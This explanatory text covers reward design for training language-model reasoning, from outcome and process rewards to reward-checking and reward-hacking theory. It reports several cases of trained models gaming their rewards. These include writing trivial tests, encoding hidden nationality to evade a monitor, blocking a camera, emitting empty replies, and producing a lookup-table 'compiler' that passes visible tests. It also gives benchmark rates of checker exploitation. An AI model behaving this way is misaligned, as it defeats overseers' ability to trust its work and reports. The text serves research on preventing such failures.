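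An outcome reward scores only the final answer, for example 1 if it matches the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. A process reward scores each step of the reasoning, usually using marks from people or from a model trained to imitate them. Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check answers, but they don't identify which steps were responsible for the result, and they give full reward to a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Process rewards need far more labelling. Interest in them grew after Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people mark every step of solutions to mathematics problems and used the marks to train a model that picks the best of many candidate solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the gain over training on final answers alone at about 8%.

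### The task-advantage ratio

In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) analyze what a language model learns about a single step from an outcome reward. They treat the model as having a fixed set of skills, which they call tasks. The model picks one task at each position in its reasoning, and training changes only how often it picks each. The model writes answers until a checker accepts one, and training then makes the choices in that answer more likely.

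The task-advantage ratio of task j at step s compares the chance of success with and without it:

$$\rho_{s,j}=\frac{\Pr(\text{accepted}\mid j\text{ chosen at step }s)}{\Pr(\text{accepted}\mid j\text{ not chosen at step }s)}$$

Their first theorem states that the expected change in the model's internal score for task j is proportional to

$$\Pr(j\mid\text{accepted})\,\bigl(1-\Pr(j)\bigr)\left(1-\frac{1}{\rho_{s,j}}\right)$$

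The first two factors can't be negative, so the ratio alone determines whether training makes the task more common (above 1) or rarer (below 1). The whole product equals the task's share of accepted answers minus its share of all answers. For example, if the model picks a task half the time, and answers succeed 60% of the time with it and 40% without it, the task appears in 60% of accepted answers. The product is then 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

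The second theorem covers problems where the right task always has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every wrong task has a ratio below 1. This has to hold for the starting model and for any model that picks the right tasks at least as often. The number of updates needed then grows with

$$\left(1+\frac1\alpha\right)S^{2}$$

where S is the number of steps, apart from logarithms and a factor that gets worse if the model starts out rarely picking the right tasks. The growth is quadratic, although the number of possible chains is exponential in S. Suppose each wrong step halves the chance of a correct answer. The right task then has a ratio of 2 at every step, however long the chain is, and α stays at 1.

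### Why parity gives no early signal

Parity is the standard hard case. The model reads d random bits from left to right and chooses whether to include each one in a running parity. The checker has a secret list of the bits that count and accepts the answer if the final parity is correct. If the model includes a bit that isn't on the list or skips one that is, its answer is correct exactly half the time, no matter how many such mistakes it makes.

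A right choice therefore helps only if every other choice is right too. When the model starts by guessing, the other d − 1 choices are all right with probability 1/2^(d−1), so the chance of success is

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\right)$$

after a right choice and 1/2 after a wrong one. The ratio is 1 + 1/2^(d−1). The advantage is not quite zero, but with ten bits the right choice appears in 50.05% of accepted answers instead of 50%, and it takes about a million accepted answers before that difference is as large as the sampling noise. With 50 bits the advantage is about 2 in 10^15.

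The signal appears only near the end of learning. If the model makes each of the other 49 choices correctly 90% of the time, the ratio is still only about 1.006, and at 99% it is about 1.6. A process reward removes the difficulty because someone who knows the list can mark each choice as the model makes it. Barzilai and colleagues cite two 2024 papers showing that models learn such parities efficiently when trained on the intermediate steps.

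Barzilai and colleagues think exponentially small advantages are unlikely in ordinary reasoning problems, where a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a right answer and a model can often recover from the mistake. That seems right for most school mathematics, but it is an assumption about the problems that the theorem doesn't establish.

A weak starting model can also fail on a very short problem. In their example, the question is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model must write two digits. The checker accepts 1-1 for either question, and 2-2 only when the question is 1. Let p be the model's starting probability of writing a 1 at each position. Writing a 1 succeeds if the other digit is also a 1, which has probability p, while writing a 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. A 1 is therefore more likely to succeed than a 2 only if p is above 1/3. Below that, training with large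 batches converges to 2-2, which the checker accepts half the time.

The flip test applies here too, because the better second digit is a 1 after a 1 and a 2 after a 2. The two positions behave like two agents that can't see each other's choices, because in this theory the choice of task depends on the position but not on what the model has already written. A real language model conditions on its first digit and could learn the right second digit for each case, after which writing a 1 first would earn more reward. The example shows how training on outcomes can go wrong, but it probably overstates how easily a real model would get stuck.

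### Parity with worked examples

In practice, training on rewards starts with a model already trained on a lot of text, including some worked solutions. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) study this case in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using the parity of all the input bits as the task. Some of their training examples are long and give the running parity after every bit. The rest are short and give only the final parity.

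With 50 bits and 25% long examples, a model trained only to predict the next token still did no better than chance after more than ten million examples when it always wrote its most probable token. It had learned the long method, since each running parity depends only on the previous one and the next bit, but it didn't use that method by default. When it sampled its tokens at random, it gave a long, correct answer about a quarter of the time and a short guess otherwise, for an accuracy of about 62.5%.

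Reinforcement learning then brought accuracy to 100% within very few updates, and the answers grew from 1 token to 50. Long answers are always right and short ones are right half the time, so the choice to write a long answer has a task-advantage ratio of 2, however many bits there are. Each round of training on accepted answers doubles the odds of a long one:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{2p}{1-p}$$

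A model that starts at p = 25% reaches 40% after one round. Once p passes 1/3, the model gives long answers by default, because after writing the first bit, which is also a possible short answer, it stops or continues with probabilities in the ratio (1 − p) to 2p. A model that starts at p = 1% passes this threshold after six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove for a simplified linear model that the whole procedure takes polynomial time unless long examples are exponentially rare. The checker in the proof inspects the whole written chain, not just the final bit, so the result is partly about process rewards. Most of the experiments worked with either kind of checker.

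The rewards here select a method the model already has rather than discover a new one. When reinforcement learning began too early, the answers sometimes got longer without becoming correct. In multiplication, accuracy rose from about 0 to about 100% in some settings where only 10% or 25% of examples showed the working. But with seven-digit numbers and working shown in 10% of examples, the model hadn't learned to write out the working before reinforcement learning began in any of three runs, so the rewards couldn't help.

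### Revealing part of the solution

Another remedy is to let the model start near the end of a correct solution. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaBack, which shows the model the question and the beginning of a correct solution, then rewards it for completing the rest. If the average reward on a question falls below a threshold, AdaBack reveals more of the solution next time. Otherwise it reveals less.

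They tested it on a chain of parities. The model receives 16 bits x₁ to x₁₆ and must write 16 pairs. The first bit of each pair, yᵢ, is free, and the second must satisfy

$$z_i=z_{i-1}\oplus y_i\oplus x_i$$

where ⊕ is addition modulo 2 and z₀ is 0. A random answer in the right format is correct once in 65,536 attempts. The reward was 1 for a fully correct answer and 0.1 for one that merely had the right format. Training used 1,024 examples and Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight language model.

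When the model imitated the examples and then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, its reward stayed at 0.1, so it had learned only the format. With AdaBack, which starts the model partway through solutions and adapts to its progress, it solved the task in under 700 iterations. An earlier method that also starts partway through solutions, but doesn't adapt, had reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

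When the model is given everything but the last pair, it succeeds about half the time by guessing, so it gets a usable signal at once. After it has learned the last pair, it learns the one before, and so on back to the start. One search with a success rate of 1/2¹⁶ becomes 16 searches with a rate of about 1/2 each. This is the same backward order as the calculation in the Bellman equation, and correct solutions supply the states to practise from. The method's main requirement is that these solutions already exist. Amani and colleagues also found no benefit for models whose earlier training had covered most of the problem types.

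### How much data outcome rewards need

Parity makes outcome rewards look hopeless without help, yet there is a theorem that seems to say the opposite. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcomes takes at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards. They assume a fixed collection of n runs of H steps each, in which only the total reward of each run is known and that total is a sum of unknown step rewards. The learner finds the step rewards that best fit the totals and then uses them as if they were real. For any policy π, the error in its estimated return is at most about

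$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where 𝓡 is the set of candidate reward functions, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and C measures coverage. C is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often π uses them and how often the data do. For a fixed error, the data needed grow with the cube of the length.

C compares the policy with the data one step at a time. Suppose the data come from travellers who pass through twenty junctions and toss a coin at each to choose between two roads. A policy that always takes the same road at a given junction takes it twice as often as the travellers do, so C is 2. Its whole route, however, is 1,048,576 times as common under the policy as in the data. Surprisingly, Jia and colleagues prove that learning from whole-route totals does not require coverage of whole routes.

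The two results are compatible, partly because of what counts as a state. If the state must also include a running remainder, and all ten remainders are about equally common, C rises to about 20. But a language model's state is the whole text so far, so the last state contains the entire run, and coverage of states becomes coverage of complete answers, as Jia and colleagues note in discussing token-level training. For the 50-bit parity with random guesses as data, C is about 10¹⁵ and the bound is useless.

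The other part of the explanation is that a theorem about data doesn't describe the path that gradient training takes. Sixty random questions with their correct parities almost always identify the secret list of 50 bits, because each one gives a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and a computer can solve the equations instantly. Gradient training instead follows the average difference between accepted answers and all answers, which is almost exactly zero on this problem. Jia and colleagues assume a learner that can find the best-fitting reward function by any means, while Barzilai and colleagues describe what one common kind of training does.

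This result about data requirements holds only if the dataset already covers what matters. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that must collect their own data. Their algorithm again needs an amount of data polynomial in the length and proportional to a measure of coverage. They also construct a two-step problem with known transitions where learning from outcome rewards requires a number of samples exponential in d, the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, about d²/ε² samples are enough to come within ε of the best policy. Each step's reward has a simple form that existing algorithms can exploit, but summing the rewards obscures it. Chen and colleagues also warn against fitting the step rewards before exploring, because an agent with a slightly wrong reward model may never visit the states that would correct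 it.

### Combining the scores of steps

Suppose the designer has a score for every step. Reinforcement learning normally adds these scores, which can reward a flawed solution more than a correct one. If each sound step scores 1 and a fatal error scores −1, a solution with eight sound steps and one fatal error totals 7, while a correct three-step solution totals only 3. The sum doesn't fit the objective, which is a correct argument, because an argument is about as good as its worst step.

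Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, therefore define the value of an answer as its lowest step score. If step w is the worst of n, the return credited to step t is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n)&t\le w\\0&t>w\end{cases}$$

Steps up to and including the worst one share the blame, since they led to it, and later steps get nothing. To fit this into ordinary training code, which expects sums, they multiply each score by a weight:

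$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

As T approaches 0, all the weight goes to the lowest score and the weighted sum becomes the minimum. At larger T, the sum only approximates the minimum. For scores of 1, −1 and 1 with T = 1, it is about −0.57 instead of −1.

"Stop Summation: Min-Form Credit Assignment Is All Process Reward Model Needs for Reasoning" describes training three Qwen2.5 language models with a scoring model that had been trained on human marks for each solution step. When the step scores were summed, training collapsed almost at once, because the models learned to write high-scoring preliminary remarks about how to approach a problem without solving it. When the minimum step score was used instead, the models did about as well as models trained with a checker for final answers, and needed only about 30% as many training steps. Adding checked answers for 10%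 of the problems gave the best result, an average of 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

Adding a step to an answer can lower the minimum step score but never raise it, so using the minimum as the reward favours short answers. Cheng and colleagues saw models shrink their answers to one step or none, which needed separate fixes. The minimum also gives no credit for recovering from a mistake.

Some methods score steps by progress. *AutoPSV* (2024) applies RUDDER's idea to reasoning, labelling each step by the change in a trained model's estimate of the probability that the solution will end correctly. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) rewards each step by its advantage, which is how much the step changes the expected result if some reference policy finishes the solution. For text, where each step is appended to the previous ones, this advantage is a difference of potentials.

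The table compares the three rules on invented answers. Sound steps score 1 and errors score −1, and the chance of success starts at one half.

| Answer | Sum | Minimum | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sound steps and a fatal error | 7 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Three sound steps, right result | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |
| An error and three sound steps that repair it, right result | 2 | −1 | +0.5 |

Jia and colleagues have since proved that using the advantages of any reference policy as step rewards keeps the same best policy. Using the expected result itself, a common shortcut, can change it. Suppose first step A leads to a final score of 7 or 5, first step B leads to 8 or 0, and the reference policy chooses between the two options with equal probability each time. The expected result is 6 after A and 4 after B. If the agent receives the expected result and then the final score, the best answer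 through A earns 6 + 7 = 13 and the best through B earns 4 + 8 = 12, so the agent chooses A and scores 7 instead of 8. If it receives the advantages, the best answer through A earns 1 + 1 = 2 and the best through B earns −1 + 4 = 3, so it chooses B and scores 8.

Progress scores are only as informative as the reference policy. If that policy guesses on the parity task with a secret list, nearly every step scores zero, as with RUDDER's predictions for the robot's switch. Zhao and colleagues' model-judged milestones (2026) avoid this by using outside knowledge of the task, but someone or something must have that knowledge.

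### Deliberately short-sighted training

Later results can be useful evidence about earlier steps, but they can also teach a model to prepare a cheat. For example, if a model writes the tests that its own program must pass, easy tests raise its later reward, and ordinary training credits that reward to the step where it wrote the tests.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut this connection. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Instead of counting expected future rewards, a MONA agent picks the action that maximises

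$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. No later reward affects the update for an earlier step. The forecast may come from a person, a written rule or another model, but it must not use the observed consequences of the action.

The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. The third was a small grid world with longer runs.

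| Setting | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | Correct but trivial tests, and programs that do little else | More useful tests, and programs that work better |
| Rewrite a loan application under a monitor, then decide on it | Nationality hidden in code in the rewritten text | No hidden nationality |
| Move blocks to a target watched by a camera | Blocks the camera, then scores twice | Scores once, as intended |

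In the test-writing task, the MONA agents got a lower measured reward than ordinary agents but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasts improved the results, but even noisy forecasts could work well.

On the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the researchers on that experiment, why a short-sighted agent wouldn't also write trivial tests, since the instructions were to reward tests only for being correct. Lindner replied that nothing would push it towards them, and that the model grading the tests probably gave thorough ones higher scores anyway. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so part of the success may be due to how the grader scored thorough tests. But ordinary training produced trivial tests with the same grader, so the short-sightedness still made a difference.

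A more basic objection is that the ideal forecast is the value function. If r^A equals the expected future reward under the best policy, the MONA formula becomes the Bellman equation, and the agent behaves like an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. Anyone who could supply such forecasts would already have solved the problem, as with shaping by the optimal values.

But the two agree only if the forecast concerns the same reward. A designer uses MONA because the written reward may be wrong. The true value function of a flawed reward would rate trivial tests highly, because they do lead to more of that reward, but an overseer who forecasts whether the tests will help produce a good program would not. This is why the forecast must not be trained on outcomes. In the experiments, the cheating could return when it was, even though the agent was still short-sighted. The objection does show that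 a MONA agent's foresight is limited to the overseer's. For example, if the overseer wrongly thinks a longer first leg is better, the traveller takes the 7.

Filan also raised an argument that Richard Ngo made in 2020. Suppose a model is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished work and approves because it would sell. If the book would be propaganda and the overseer fails to see that, the approval rewards the first step of a harmful plan. Lindner had conceded earlier in the interview that a very capable system might find ways to make a bad plan look good. But the plan would have to look at least as good as an honest one at each step, and Lindner expects that the first steps towards a cheat will usually look odd. This defence depends on the overseer's judgement, and although MONA removes the incentive to set up later rewards, Farquhar and colleagues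 state that the incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step remains.

The method also gives up good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that leading players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer forecasting the move's value would have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, but they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they judged that those systems could do only limited harm.

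## Checking the reward and the trained agent

Before training an agent, a designer can catch many faulty rewards by doing some arithmetic on a small instance of the problem. Other faults appear only after the agent has trained on the reward for a long time.

### Before training

The first check is to list every run of a small instance with its score and return, then count the pairs of runs that the score and return rank in opposite orders. The instance must include whatever makes the objective hard, so for remainders, some totals must pass 10.

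The traveller's four routes make six pairs. The table gives the routes' returns under three rewards: the size of each leg, 1 point each for the 4 and the 5, and the change in the running remainder.

| Route | Score | Leg sizes | 1 each for the 4 and the 5 | Change in remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 7-1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 4-1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 7-5 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversed pairs | | 3 | 2, plus a tie | 0 |

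Using leg sizes as rewards reverses every pair that includes 7-5 and ranks the worst route first. The second reward causes almost as many reversals but ranks the correct route first, so the designer should check the top of the ranking as well as the number of reversals. The designer should also check for ties, because a reward of 0 for everything reverses nothing. Without ties, any leg rewards cause at least two reversals, because the second leg with the higher reward is the wrong choice after one of the first legs, and the first leg with the higher reward is the wrong choice before one of the second legs. In larger problems, the linear program of Abel and colleagues can determine whether any memoryless reward would work.

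The second check is to add up the step rewards on every run and compare the total with the score. A difference that is the same for every run is harmless. If the difference varies, the reward can rank the wrong policy highest when outcomes are random, even if it ranks individual runs correctly. A likely cause is that the reward doesn't subtract the remaining potential when the run ends.

Third, the designer should repeat both checks with the discount factor that the agent will use. At γ = 0.9, the remainder rewards give returns of 8.5, 7.9, 4.9 and 2.5, which are still in the right order. There is one reversal when γ is just below 0.75, two when it is just below 0.5, and three when it is below 0.3. Discounting distorts returns more on long runs, so this check should include some runs as long as the agent will face.

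If there are too many runs to list, the designer can have someone rank a sample. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the count of reversals into a number between −1 and 1, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, Q is the number they rank in opposite ways, X is the number that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The three rewards in the table get values of 0, 0.18 and 1. The first two values are close, but an agent trained on one of those rewards scores 2 and an agent trained on the other scores 9.

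The sample can include gambles. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that crashes one time in ten and otherwise drives safely averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. These four options form six pairs, and the reward reverses one of them, which gives a coefficient of 0.67.

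They also asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a small grid world. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. However, the ranking used to compute the coefficient came from the task's own performance measure, and a human expert would be less consistent. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient predicted which agents would turn out better only when there were enough comparisons, and that the 40 or so available in its main experiments were probably too few.

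### After training

The designer should first score the trained agent on the objective itself and compare that score with the agent's return. If the return is high and the score is low, the reward is wrong, as with the traveller who takes 7-5 for a return of 12. If both are low, the learning algorithm may have failed. For example, an agent that is rewarded for changes in the remainder and takes 4-1 earns 5 when it could have earned 9, so the reward isn't the problem.

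A good score doesn't prove that the reward is right. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that an agent may behave well only until its best option becomes unreachable, as when roadworks close the traveller's 4. The designer can test for this by blocking the best option and scoring the agent again.

The designer can next check whether the agent uses the memory state by randomizing it. On the map where a coin toss picks the first leg, this means showing the agent a remainder of 4 or 7 at random instead of the real one. The average score of an agent that uses the remainder drops from 8.5 to 6. If the score doesn't change, the agent is ignoring the remainder, which is a fault on this map but not on one where the same route is always best.

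The designer should test the agent on longer runs than it trained on. For example, an agent that counts its visits to a switch to track parity can pass on short runs and fail on long ones, because small errors build up. Scores that drift towards chance as runs get longer suggest that the agent's memory is unreliable.

### When two rewards are safe substitutes

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an agent can safely optimise one reward in place of another. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

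$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Moving from one policy to the other then improves one return and worsens the other. They prove that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equal.

The reason is easiest to see when the agent can toss a coin before the run to choose between policies. Suppose two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither ranks all policies equal. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Suppose a third policy is 60% of the way from worst to best under the first reward and 40% under the second. A fair coin toss between the best and worst policies is at 50% under both, so the first reward ranks it below the third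 policy and the second ranks it above, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy must therefore be equally far from worst to best under both rewards, so the two rankings are identical.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and doing so is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively. A reward of 1 per room is safe if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, since any two rooms are worth more than any one. But it isn't safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic every night and the bedroom one night in five earns an average reward of 1.2 per night and is worth 1.3, while cleaning just the kitchen every night earns 1 and is worth 2.

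The theorem also covers sets of nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, so considering only those policies doesn't help. For a finite set of policies, there is always some safe substitute reward that isn't equivalent to the original, but most learning algorithms pass through stochastic policies during training. Skalse, Howe and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, because it counts every disagreement between the two rewards, even over policies that no training process would find. A reward that is hackable under this definition may therefore never cause trouble.

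*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition. The substitute reward only has to correlate with the true one on the states and actions of an ordinary base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising it leaves the agent worse off than that policy. For example, the base policy could be a traveller who tosses a coin at every junction and scores 6 on average. On those trips, leg sizes correlate at about 0.47 with changes in the remainder, yet an agent trained on leg sizes scores 2. A reward that tracks the objective during ordinary behaviour can therefore fail badly once an agent optimises it.

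### Distances between rewards

Comparing two rewards number by number is misleading, because shaping can change every number without changing the best policy. Gleave and colleagues remove the shaping first. Their distance, EPIC, replaces each reward R with

$$C(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')-m(s)+\gamma\,\bigl(m(s')-\bar m\bigr)$$

where m(s) is the average reward for taking a random action in s and landing in a random state, and m̄ is the average of m over random states. Raising the potential of s lowers both R(s, a, s′) and m(s), so the change cancels. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for opposites.

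If an agent optimises reward B instead of A, its loss under A is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where K is the most that either optimal policy overuses any transition compared with the collection. The bound holds even in environments the designer hasn't seen, but it is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, no loss can exceed 2/(1 − γ), so with K = 10 the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below 1/80.

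*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines distances that also account for transition probabilities. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, which is the most the true return can fall when an agent switches to a policy that the substitute ranks at least as high. Both bounds are multiples of the gap between the best and worst policies. For leg sizes, the worst-case loss is 7 points, from 4-5 to 7-5, which is the whole gap. EPIC has no such guarantee because its bound depends on the size of the rewards, not on how far apart policies can score.

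In random environments with 32 states, a STARC distance correlated with the actual loss at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In continuous environments, estimates from samples can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, a shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of the correct 0, and the exact opposite of the true reward had an estimated distance of 1.71. The four candidate rewards were still ranked in the expected order, so such estimates are more useful for ranking rewards than for certifying one.

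Both distances need a correct reward to compare with. No such reward exists on the traveller's plain map, but once the state includes the remainder, the change in the remainder can serve as the reference.

### Bad decomposition and wrong objectives

In 2016 Clark and Amodei described an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. Like the bicycle that rode in circles, it earned local rewards that didn't add up to the objective. The objective of winning the race was clear, so the fault was in how it was decomposed into local rewards.

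In other cases the score for the whole run is wrong. To tell the two cases apart, the designer can apply the written objective to the agent's highest-return runs. If the runs score badly, the step rewards are wrong. If they score well but a person still rejects them, the objective or the program that checks it is wrong. For example, if the traveller's employer really wanted short trips, counting reversals against the modulo-10 score would never reveal that.

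*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found both bad decomposition and exploitation of the checker in programs written by AI agents. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the same features. One database was badly decomposed. Its code for joining, grouping and filtering tables didn't share information, so it passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. In another case, the agent exploited the checker with a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of the expected outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search had already produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but dropped it for its lower visible score.

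Adding visible tests of combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 percentage points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task, where the agent struggled to satisfy the larger set of tests. Severe gaps were also more common on long tasks, with the 90th-percentile gap growing by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size.

Training on step scores can fail because the scores are combined badly or because the scores themselves are wrong, and both can happen in one experiment. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on the sum of its step scores, its average on mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.5% to about 30% within 80 training steps. Using the minimum score instead avoided that collapse. At training step 270, however, the step rewards rose while correct answers fell sharply, because the model had learned to write empty replies or remarks such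 as "Thank you." The scoring model gave these high marks because it judged each step with no information about whether anything followed. A different rule for combining the scores would not have fixed this, since the scores themselves were wrong.

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports two similar failures. When 40% of the reward was the average step score, models wrote more and more steps. When the reward came from a judge model that didn't enforce a strict answer format, models failed the given problem, appended a different, already solved problem, and got full marks. Their accuracy on the benchmarks fell to nearly zero.

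One remedy is to use step rewards early in training and then remove them. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained agents to edit film trailers. When the weight on step rewards stayed constant, those rewards kept rising while the agents made redundant tool calls, finished fewer tasks and got lower outcome scores. On three of the four kinds of task, the final agents did worse than agents trained on outcomes alone. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50 gave the best overall score, 0.447, compared with 0.413 for outcomes alone. Most of the benefit came from the longest tasks.

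Mixing in some checked answers is less dependable. Cheng and colleagues kept training stable by doing this for 10% of problems, but *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found that the same proportion didn't necessarily delay reward hacking or improve the final model.

A designer also can't rely on the training reward to reveal the problem. In one case from *What Broke & Why* (2026), the reward stayed at about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out data fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum length didn't help, which suggested that the reward itself was the cause.

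MONA limits cheating that takes several steps to set up. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) instead proposes screening the experiences the agent learns from. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method simulates further training with and without it, and discards the experience if including it lowers the agent's current estimate of its return. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. If the estimates are always within ε of the true return, accepting an experience lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. The method needs initial data free of hacking and estimates accurate enough to distinguish hacks.

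Models vary widely in how often they exploit a faulty checker. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On five other benchmarks, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that confirmed violations generally became more common with successive releases before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The rates also depend on what each task leaves open to exploit, such as network access, so they don't measure a fixed trait of the models. These results still give designers a reason to retest a checker whenever they train or deploy a stronger model.
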